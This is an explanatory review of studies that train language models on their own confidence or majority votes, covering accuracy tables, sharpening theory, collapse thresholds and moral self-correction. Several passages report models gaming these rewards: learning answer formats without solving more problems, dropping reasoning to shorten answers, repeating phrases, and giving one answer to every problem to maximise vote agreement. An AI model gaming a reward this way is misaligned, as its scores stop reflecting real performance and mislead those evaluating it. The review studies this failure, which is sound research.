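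Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from uniform. With a vocabulary of two tokens, it is 0.02 for a 60–40 split, 0.51 for 90–10 and 1.61 for 99–1. It grows without limit as the probability of the unlikely tokens approaches zero, whereas entropy can't fall below zero.

The majority vote depends only on final answers, not on token probabilities. If five of eight responses end in 12, each of those five gets a reward of 1, even if the correct answer is 7.

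### Gains on Qwen, little on Llama

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of lowering entropy. In the simplest, fine-tuning, the model writes one response to each problem, and training adjusts its weights to lower the entropy of the next-token distributions along that response, much as Tent does with image labels. The reinforcement learning method samples four responses and rewards either low token entropy or high log probability. The third method adjusts the raw next-token scores as the model writes, without changing its weights.

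The first two versions trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 35,000 mathematics problems and a related model on 25,000 coding problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and two coding tests. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and here they used correct answers.

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 22.3% |
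| Correct answers, GRPO | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| Correct answers, RLOO | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning to lower entropy | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Log-probability reward | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Token-entropy reward | 42.9% | 27.0% |

The token-entropy reward came within about a point of the better supervised method on both subjects. But the researchers chose when to stop each reinforcement learning run based on its validation-set results, so these figures don't show what longer training would have done.

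The same training barely helped Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its average on the mathematics tests was 19.6% before training, at most 20.5% after entropy minimization and 25.6% after training on correct answers. On one of the tests, all three entropy methods lowered its accuracy from 22.4% to about 19%. Entropy minimization also barely helped a Qwen model predict individual people's values, where accuracy went from 65.9% to at most 66.3%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method depends on the model already being more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

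The version that leaves the model's weights unchanged lowers entropy by taking 5 to 15 gradient steps on the raw scores at each token, stopping at a set minimum. Without that minimum, the method would amount to always choosing the top token. Qwen2.5-32B solved 10.7% of the full problems in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, with this method and 4.6% without it. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.2%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 65 problems, in which case Qwen's gain would be four problems.

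Lowering the temperature at each token until entropy reached a target often worked as well as adjusting the scores. On the mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 40.5% normally, 42.0% with adjusted scores and 43.3% with adjusted temperature. Always choosing the top token gave only 40.8%, so accuracy didn't rise steadily as token choices became more certain.

### Better answers or better formatting?

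Automatic graders usually count a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in the required format, such as inside a box. A model can therefore raise its score by learning the format, without solving more problems.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their method, RENT, rewards low token entropy. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward for correct formatting alone. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

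| Test | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 64.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 65.2% | 74.9% | 82.7% |
| AMC (high-school competition) | 46.6% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| AIME (harder high-school competition) | 21.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 5.8% | 34.9% | 34.5% |

Formatting can account for all of the gain on GPQA, slightly more than half of the gain on MATH500, and less than half of the gain on GSM8K. For every benchmark except GSM8K, the model trained on the test questions, though without their answers. Most of these gains are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on new problems.

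With a different Qwen model, RENT did about as well as a majority-vote reward on four of the tests and better on AIME (27.0% against 17.2%). AIME has only 30 questions, so the difference is about three questions. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that votes provide too little feedback on hard problems. They also found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy, while confidence near the beginning had little connection to it.

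In another experiment, formatting explained the entire gain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with the self-certainty reward and sorted its MATH500 responses by answer and format. Before training, 291 answers were correct, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 steps, 289 were correct and only one of those was in the wrong format. The score had risen although the model solved no more problems. After 40 steps, only 261 answers were correct. (The paper's text gives 235, but its breakdown and its accuracy figure both imply 261.)

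### Early peak, later decline

Zhang and colleagues followed several models for 80 training steps. The table gives their accuracy on MATH500 with the self-certainty reward.

| | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
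| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |

The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start, probably because it already followed the required format. The model with extra mathematical training was still improving at the end. According to Zhang and colleagues, *One-Shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) also found gains on a model with this kind of training, using a single unlabeled problem.

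The choice of reward also mattered. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over the 80 steps, while Qwen2.5-3B collapsed before step 40.

One problem in the paper is to find the remainder when a polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$. The original Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct remainder, $-13x+3$, after about 2,800 tokens but kept checking it until it reached its output limit. After 40 steps of training with the token-entropy reward, it gave the correct answer in a short solution. After 80 steps, it set up the calculation correctly but made a mistake adding the $x$ terms and gave $-5x+3$ without checking.

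Zhang and colleagues describe this as a change from underconfidence to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" usually come at points of high entropy, so training to reduce entropy makes them rarer. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell by more than a third with the self-certainty reward. This can help a model that checks too much, but it also leaves fewer chances to catch mistakes.

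Researchers have proposed that a model benefits from training on its own confidence only if its entropy starts high. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or less improved little or not at all. However, the mixtures differed in more than entropy, presumably including how well they already followed the format.

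Starting entropy also seems to be a poor guide to how long a model can train safely. In experiments by He and colleagues, base models from the Qwen and Llama families started with higher entropy than fine-tuned relatives but collapsed sooner. The Qwen base model's rewards were almost entirely wrong by step 200, while its fine-tuned relative's rewards stayed more than 80% correct throughout.

### Sharpening

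He and colleagues explain both the gains and the decline by sharpening. In their analysis, each update looks for a new model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_k$ is the current model and $\beta$, the regularization strength, sets the penalty for moving away from it. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

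where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

With a majority-vote reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for responses that give the majority answer and 1 for all others. If the majority answer has a total probability of $p$, the optimum of one update gives it

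$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 1$, this is 1.63 / 2.03, or about 80%. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the majority answer gains the same 20 percentage points whether it is right or wrong. If the problem has only two possible answers, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.50 in both cases. Log loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22 if the majority is right and rises from 0.92 to 1.62 if it is wrong.

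Each such update multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, two more updates would raise the majority answer's probability from 80% to 92% and then 97%.

He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 under two assumptions. The most common answer must stay the same throughout training, and every update must cover at least some fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to its optimum. Once $p$ is close to 1, an update that covers exactly this fraction multiplies the remaining probability, $1-p$, by about

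$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta}).$$

With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 0.37 if every update reaches its optimum and 0.94 if each update goes a tenth of the way. The paper's main text gives a weaker version of the second assumption, which requires only that $p$ rise at every step. That wouldn't be enough, because $p$ could keep rising and still level off below 1.

In the limit, responses that lead to the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities. The model then always gives that answer, but the reasoning before it can still vary.

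To check the theorem, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer made up 7% to 15% of the samples at the start, so "majority" is a loose term here. On all four problems, the same answer stayed the most common throughout training and made up at least 98.5% of the samples after 50 steps.

The other rewards can sharpen a model toward a different answer. If the reward is the log probability of the whole response and $\beta = 1$, an update that reaches its optimum makes each response's probability proportional to the square of its current value. This is the same as halving the temperature over whole responses. The earlier model begins its reasoning in one of three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The first leads to "no" and the other two to "yes", so "yes" starts at 60%. A majority-vote reward would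 make the model surer of "yes". With the log-probability reward, "yes" falls to 54% after one full update and 42% after two, because the single most likely response ends in "no".

He and colleagues only sketch a proof for rewards other than the majority vote, and the sketch doesn't cover self-certainty. Zhang and colleagues fill part of this gap by showing that a small update with the self-certainty reward lowers entropy in a simplified model where each response's score can change independently.

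### What the theorem leaves out

Sharpening by itself doesn't explain why accuracy falls. If the most common answer to every problem stayed the same, long training would leave a model as accurate as its original majority vote.

Real models can end up well above or below that level. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 AIME 2024 problems with a majority-vote reward. The original model's majority vote over 1,024 samples was right on 50.8% of the problems, but the trained model's single responses were right 68.1% of the time. The most common answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on some problems.

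In another experiment, the researchers collected votes on 1,024 problems once and then made 1,024 updates without collecting new ones. By the end, the model always gave the answers that had won the original votes, as the theorem predicts for a fixed reward. Its accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems fell to zero.

The theorem treats each problem separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that sharpens the answer to one problem also changes the answers to others, which may improve or worsen them. The same was true of Tent, whose scales and shifts apply to every image.

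### Rise and fall on 17,000 problems

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. They tested both versions on competition problems outside the training set. At first the model trained on votes did at least as well as the one trained on correct answers. Later its accuracy fell while the average vote reward kept rising, and the rewards matched those from an answer key less often.

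The researchers varied the sampling temperature, update batch size, number of samples per problem and penalty for diverging from the original model. Nearly every setting ended in a decline. The most stable combination they found still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The model collapsed sooner with more samples per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with 8. A larger sample identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, but that answer may still be wrong. The penalty for diverging from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

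### Slow decline, short answers and repetition

How a model fails depends on the reward. With majority votes or self-certainty as the reward, accuracy declined gradually, and the model did not collapse within one pass through the data.

When the reward was sequence probability, responses kept getting shorter. This reward is the product of the token probabilities, so each extra token lowers it unless the model is certain of that token. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning.

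Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but rewards repetition. Models trained on token entropy, or on the average log probability of their tokens, began to repeat themselves. A phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict, so repeating it lowers the average entropy without making the answer any more certain, as the fixed text did in the earlier yes-or-no example. Agarwal and colleagues summed token entropies without dividing by length, so their reward favored short responses instead.

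### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues also trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, using average log probability as the reward. On 22 of them, 100 rounds of training made the model more confident in its top answer without changing whether it was correct. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

The outcome depended on which of the sampled responses got the highest reward. In the two cases that improved, this response was usually correct even though the model's top answer was wrong. In the case that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

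Training on wrong answers can help with other problems. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained the model on each one separately. Every time, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But the same two problems had improved in the first experiment, so the model was already close to solving them. A general increase in confidence may have been enough to correct its answers.

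A broader test gave a similar result using 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training on these majority answers still raised accuracy on two sets of competition problems. The small number of problems probably mattered, because majority-vote training on 512 or more problems consistently collapsed.

These gains are real but hard to interpret. Rewarding wrong answers can't teach the model the correct ones, so the improvement must come from something the problems have in common. Better formatting is one possible explanation, given what Zhang and colleagues found.

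### Rewards from checking the answer

A reward based on a model's own confidence changes as training changes the model it is meant to evaluate. A program's tests or a proof checker would give the same result for the same output however confident the model became. For this reason, He and colleagues expect rewards from outside checks to support longer training.

Their own experiment used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution can be hard to find but takes only a calculation to check. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles and rewarded solutions that passed a check. Both models became more accurate than they did with the average log-probability reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the models found incorrect solutions that passed the check. Their accuracy then partly recovered, and the share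 of correct solutions kept rising.

However, the same model carried out the check in response to a separate prompt, so the check was not fully external. Its quality depended on the model and the prompt's wording. The smaller base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. The experiment supports asking a model to verify a solution instead of measuring how sure it was when writing it, but it doesn't test an independent checker.

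### Selective internal feedback

Other researchers have tried to make confidence a better reward. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) begins with Intuitor, a method that rewards average self-certainty. Between steps 30 and 80 of training, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero. The model failed much faster than its base version did with the same reward in He and colleagues' experiments, so the training setup evidently matters a great deal.

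In one response from late in training, the model repeatedly listed the divisors of 284 but left out 142, even though it had earlier calculated 284/2 = 142. Its self-certainty was higher than at the best point in training.

Lu and colleagues suspected that the average loses too much information, because very high certainty on some tokens can outweigh doubt on others. Their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain and averages the certainty in ten windows along this ranking. One response beats another if its certainty is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses to the same problem (six of the other seven when there are eight responses), and 0 otherwise.

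SIF also ignores responses that are too short. It skips any problem whose responses all get the same reward, so the model doesn't have to learn from cases where no response clearly stands out.

The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests. The SIF figures come from the end of training, while the figures for Intuitor and for training on correct answers come from when each model did best on held-out problems.

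| | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF did better than training on correct answers with both Qwen models. This is surprising for a method without labels, but it may partly reflect how little the labeled runs gained in this setup. On Llama, training with a majority-vote reward reached 27.1%, which was higher than SIF.

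Simpler changes to Intuitor didn't prevent the decline. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only the two responses with the highest average self-certainty, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. When they kept Intuitor's reward but discarded 40% of the responses at random, accuracy ended at 15.1%. Comparing responses across the whole range of certainty therefore seems to matter more than using a yes-or-no reward or training on less data.

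SIF slows the decline but doesn't eliminate it. From the middle to the end of training, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF and from 68.6% to 24.6% with Intuitor. A wrong response still gets the reward if, in most windows, the model is more confident in its tokens than in those of the competing responses. The experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters. In separate runs that adapted models to unlabeled test questions, SIF's gains lasted for all 80 steps, but the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed only after about 1,000 steps.

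## Why can training on majority votes end with one answer to every problem?

With enough training problems, a model trained on majority votes can end up giving the same answer to all of them. This is unexpected because the reward sharpens the model's output on each problem toward its most common answer to that problem, so different problems should keep different answers.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* After 1,200 steps, the model answered "1" to every problem, usually alongside a few unrelated words. These words were nearly random, so token entropy was very high even though the final answer no longer varied. A check for low token entropy would have missed this collapse.

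A model can also keep reasoning through each problem after its final answers have collapsed to a single value. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that worked out 68.4 grams for a chemistry problem and the correct formula for a mechanics problem, then gave 0 as the final answer to both. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0.

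### Stable with 128 problems, unstable with 512

He and colleagues found that this kind of failure depends on the number of training problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems from one collection. Every run made 600 updates with 32 problems each, so training covered the smallest subset 600 times and the largest just over once.

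Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the model kept raising its vote reward in ways that made its answers less accurate. The researchers repeated the runs on the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

One proposed explanation is that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the KL divergence between the trained and original models was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This confirms that the model changed less with the smaller set, but doesn't explain why training on more problems should lead it to give the same answer to all of them.

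Shafayat and colleagues had proposed a reason. With only 30 problems, the model soon agrees with itself on all of them, and the reward stops changing it. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers vary, and the model can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every problem.

Other factors matter besides the number of problems. When the same researchers trained the model only on the third of their problems where its votes agreed most, several thousand in all, it didn't collapse in three passes. In *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), by contrast, Qwen2.5-3B collapsed after ten rounds of training on 500 problems, so the researchers cut the training to four rounds.

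### A parameter that all problems share

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size with a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers, + and −. If $p$ is the probability of +, the answer's logit is $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when both answers are equally likely. The logit of problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

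where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, $v$ could represent a preference for a particular number or answer format.

Suppose training draws three answers per problem and rewards those in the majority. A + answer is in the majority unless the other two are both −, so its chance of a reward is $1-(1-p)^2$. The chance for a − answer is $1-p^2$. The difference is $2p-1$, and the gradient of the log probabilities contributes a factor of $p(1-p)$. The average push on the logit is therefore

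$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This push is always toward the answer that is already ahead. It grows until $p$ reaches about 79% (a logit of 1.32), then shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain.

The rise and fall of $F$ determines what happens when all the logits shift by chance in the same direction. If two problems have logits of 0.5 and −0.5, their pushes on $v$ cancel, but after a common shift of 0.1 they no longer do. The table compares this pair with two problems on which the model is more confident.

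| Logits before the shift | Logits after the shift | Pushes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.6 and −0.4 | 0.0666 and −0.0474 | 0.0192 |
| 2 and −2 | 2.1 and −1.9 | 0.0760 and −0.0837 | −0.0077 |

If the sum is positive, the shared parameter moves further in the direction of the shift, and if it is negative, the parameter moves back. Undecided problems, with logits between −1.32 and 1.32, amplify a common shift, while confident ones damp it.

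### The critical number of problems

Whether the shift grows large enough to change any answers depends on how long the problems stay undecided. With $N$ problems and a learning rate of $\eta$, the average change in a logit is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because each update uses only a few problems and any one problem comes up less often. The second term doesn't shrink, because every update changes $v$. With more problems, each one takes longer to become confident, which leaves more time for the common shift to grow.

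To find the total growth, suppose half the problems start with a logit of $a$ and the other half with $-a$. Each problem sharpens at a rate of $da/dt = (\eta/N)F(a)$, while a small common shift $w$ grows at a rate of $dw/dt = \eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w$, where $F'$ is the slope of $F$ with respect to the logit. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

$$\frac{d\log w}{da} = \lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

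Adding this up from the starting logit to 1.32, where $F$ has its maximum $F^* \approx 0.096$, gives a total growth in $\log w$ of $\lambda^2N\log[F^*/F(a)]$. In Ding's simulations, the problems collapsed onto one answer once this quantity passed about 2.6. The critical number of problems is therefore

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\log[F^*/F(a)]}.$$

With a coupling of 0.2, the formula gives these values:

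| Initial logit | Initial confidence | $\log[F^*/F(a)]$ | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.514 | 126 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.057 | 1,130 |
| Above 1.32 | Above 79% | – | No collapse at any size |

Raising initial confidence from 62% to 73% thus makes the critical number nine times as large. This may be why the problems with the strongest majorities were safer to train on. It also fits the finding that base models, which start with higher entropy, collapse sooner than their fine-tuned counterparts.

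The simulations drew random answers and took actual votes. At the start, the most common answer was correct for 80% of the problems. In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell to 50% while the vote reward rose to 0.999. The constant in the formula ranged from 2.1 to 3.6 across couplings and starting logits, so the predicted sizes are approximate. With a coupling of 0.2 and a starting logit of 0.5, the formula predicted a threshold of 126 problems, but the simulated threshold was about 100.

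When every problem started at a logit above 1.32, no answers changed, even with training ten times as long. High average confidence wasn't enough to prevent collapse, though. A set in which 70% of the problems started at a logit of 2 and the rest at 0.3 still collapsed once it had about 14,700 problems.

More samples per problem raised the threshold, from 548 problems with three samples to 1,557 with sixteen. This seems to conflict with the language-model experiments, where collapse came sooner with more samples. But those experiments used about 17,000 problems, which may be far above the threshold in either case, and a larger vote also pushes harder on undecided problems.

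The instability depends on taking new votes as the model changes. If each problem keeps the label that won its first vote, a shift toward + across all problems weakens the push on those labeled + and strengthens the opposing push on those labeled −, so the shift dies out. In line with this, Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable with fixed labels from the original model. But fixed labels don't guarantee good answers elsewhere, as the earlier experiment with fixed votes on 1,024 problems showed.

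The formula can reproduce the threshold that He and colleagues found. If their model's initial logits were about 0.5, a coupling between 0.1 and 0.2 would put the critical size between 128 and 512. But neither value was measured in their model, so the match doesn't test the theory.

### Removing and restoring the shared direction

Ding tested the mechanism more directly in small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. After brief training on correct answers, the networks were 82% to 92% accurate. They then trained on their own majority votes.

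One version of the network took its output for the original input and subtracted its output for the same input with the halves swapped. Any change that raised both outputs equally canceled out, which removed the shared direction. Ding then restored that direction by adding an adjustable bias toward one answer. The table gives the number of runs that collapsed and the strength of the added coupling relative to a problem's effect on its own logit.

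| Added shared coupling | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 168 |
| 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| 1 or 3 | 335 of 336 |

The first result follows partly from the design, because a network that must reverse its answer when the halves are swapped can't give the same answer to every possible input. The other two results are stronger evidence, because the bias made a single answer possible without directly rewarding it.

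An ordinary version of the network, without the subtraction, also became less stable with more problems. At the lowest sampling temperature, one such network did not collapse in any of six runs with 16 problems, but collapsed in all six with 512 or more. Raising the temperature made the networks less certain and also made collapse more common.

Shared parameters can also protect against collapse. Training on one problem may make the model more confident in its existing answers to other problems, whatever those answers are. The model then becomes confident on all the problems sooner, and if this effect is strong enough, the theory predicts no collapse at any size.

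Ding measured both kinds of coupling before training and used them in the simulation to predict the outcome of each run. When a collapsed run and a stable run were paired at random, the collapsed run had the higher predicted probability of collapse about 87% of the time. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, averaging 46% when 71% of the runs collapsed. For whole settings, the predictions fell on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, slightly less often than a rule that always predicts collapse (73%).

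Part of the problem is that the couplings changed during training. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the first pass through the data. But the couplings in the ordinary networks changed much less, and the theory doesn't explain why one of those networks, which started with almost no undecided problems, still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

### Balanced answers at chance accuracy

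If the trouble is a common shift toward one answer, a reward for varied answers should oppose it, as it does in image classifiers. Ding added a bonus of $\beta H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of + over a batch and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus. This changes the growth rate of a common shift from $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)$ to

$$\eta\lambda^2\left(F'(a) - 4\beta\,[p(1-p)]^2\right).$$

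For a completely undecided problem, $F'$ is 1/8 and $p(1-p)$ is 1/4, so the growth stops at a weight of $\beta = 1/2$. A smaller weight is enough for problems where the model is more confident. In the simulations, no run with a weight of 1/2 or more collapsed, and accuracy stayed at 78% when the problems started at a logit of 0.5.

In the Transformer, the bonus prevented collapse onto one answer at weights of 0.5 or more. Seven of eight runs collapsed without it, two of eight at a weight of 0.25, and none of 24 at the higher weights. But the bonus did not preserve accuracy, which stayed near 50% on new inputs at every weight. The network learned to answer + to about half the inputs and − to the rest with high confidence, following a rule that had little to do with the task.

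This happened because some of a network's many shared directions raise the logits of half the problems and lower those of the other half, which leaves the average answer unchanged. Once the bonus had stopped the shift toward a single answer, one of these directions could grow instead. The final network had low entropy on each input and high marginal entropy, as an accurate network would.

### Evidence from pretrained models

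Ding's experiments did not include a pretrained language model, but Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, trained two with majority votes or similar rewards. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter from ten options, and it ended up giving the same letter for most of them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote full solutions to 128 mathematics problems. It became nearly certain of its answers to most of the problems it had been unsure about, but its accuracy rose from 35% to 48%, so it can't have been giving every problem the same answer.

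Training on the smaller set produced the common answer, so the number of problems can't be the whole explanation either. The difference would fit Ding's theory if the coupling is stronger when every question uses the same ten letters, but Hwang and Hwang did not measure the coupling.

They also tested a bonus for rare answers, which kept answers from collapsing on nearly all the mathematics problems, but accuracy was 37% with the bonus and 48% without it. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single problem in isolation, a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is ahead.

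In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed on mathematics after majority-vote training did about as well as before on coding and general knowledge tests. Those tests don't require a final answer in a box, so the change shared across problems may mainly affect what the model puts in the box. Models that collapsed after training on self-certainty or token entropy also got worse on the coding and general knowledge tests.

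Sharing parameters can also correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared updates from majority votes with updates from correct answers in five language models and found that their average directions were the same within measurement error. On problems outside the training set, the most common answer changed from wrong to correct about three times as often as expected from sampling variation alone. Over a full run, training on correct answers still led to more accurate majority votes, so the two kinds of update don't have identical effects.

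Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in a 14-billion-parameter model, but He and colleagues compared dataset sizes on a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) applies a related theory to pretrained Qwen and Llama models, using 500 multiple-choice questions per model with single-letter answers. Ding's formula for the critical number of problems still needs to be tested on large models that write out their reasoning. Researchers would need to measure the couplings and initial confidence before training, predict the critical number, and then train on sets with more and fewer problems than that.

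## Does self-correction work by reducing uncertainty?

A language model can also become more certain during a conversation, without any change to its weights. In intrinsic self-correction, a user asks the model to improve its answer without saying what is wrong with it. The model then writes a new answer with the whole conversation as context.

*On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) concluded that self-correction works because it reduces the model's uncertainty. A revised version, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), made the same argument about requests to avoid toxic or stereotyped answers.

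Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that models with at least 22 billion parameters could avoid harmful outputs when instructed to. They suggested that this is because models of this size can follow instructions and have learned concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination. Liu and colleagues, who saw gains in a smaller model, add to this earlier explanation that the concepts lower the model's uncertainty.

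### Repeating the instruction

Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests on a version of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 for two tasks with images. Of the six tasks, the bias and detoxification tasks matter most here. In the bias task, the model answers multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups and is told to avoid stereotypes. In the detoxification task, it completes sentences that tend to lead to toxic language, and in each new round it is asked for a less toxic completion.

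The researchers scored 10 rounds of detoxification and 5 rounds of bias questions. They measured uncertainty over 20 rounds, using semantic entropy for the completions and the probabilities of the answer options for the bias questions. Performance on all six tasks was better with instructions than without. The table gives the round at which each quantity stopped changing much.

| | Bias questions | Detoxification |
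|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1 | About 6 |
| Calibration error | 1 or 2 | About 6 |
| Uncertainty | About 10 | About 10 |

These results are the strongest evidence for the claim. Uncertainty and calibration error fell while performance improved, and performance then held steady instead of declining as it did in models trained on their own confidence. The 2024 paper also describes the model as underconfident at the start. If so, becoming more certain could have improved its calibration.

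### From instruction to concept to certainty

The proposed explanation is that the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, the concept reduces uncertainty, and the answers settle at a better level. "Concept" here means the moral orientation of a text, such as toxic or non-toxic. To measure it, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. The classifier's weights define a direction for toxicity, and they compared the hidden states in each round with that direction. For stereotypes, they compared them with the hidden states of biased statements instead.

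They connect concepts to uncertainty with the formula

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c, x)\,p(c \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the response and $c$ is either the moral or the immoral concept. This follows from the rules of probability, but it doesn't imply that a moral concept lowers uncertainty. Suppose the immoral concept always leads to the same insult, while the moral one leads to four different polite replies with equal probability. If the probability of the moral concept rises from 50% to 90%, the entropy rises from 1.39 to 1.57, because there are more ways to be polite.

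The first version of the 2024 paper had another formula that conflicts with the idea that the moral concept settles at a stable level. It multiplies the probabilities that each part of the conversation activates the concept. If these are 0.9 for every instruction and 0.8 for every response, each new round multiplies the total by 0.72, and after six more rounds about 14% of the original value is left. Under this formula, the concept would eventually vanish however good the instructions were. The revised paper drops the formula.

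The researchers also tested whether changes in the concept measure could predict changes in uncertainty. For each of 2,000 detoxification prompts, they picked two rounds at random and computed how the measure had changed between them at every layer. They trained a simple classifier on 1,600 prompts to predict from these changes whether uncertainty had gone up. On the other 400, it was right 83% of the time, averaged over five runs.

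That accuracy is hard to interpret without a base rate, which the researchers don't give. Cases where uncertainty stayed the same counted as decreases. If uncertainty fell or stayed the same in 80% of the pairs, a classifier that always predicted "not higher" would be 80% accurate, and the concept measure would add only three points. If the pairs were evenly split, it would add 33 points.

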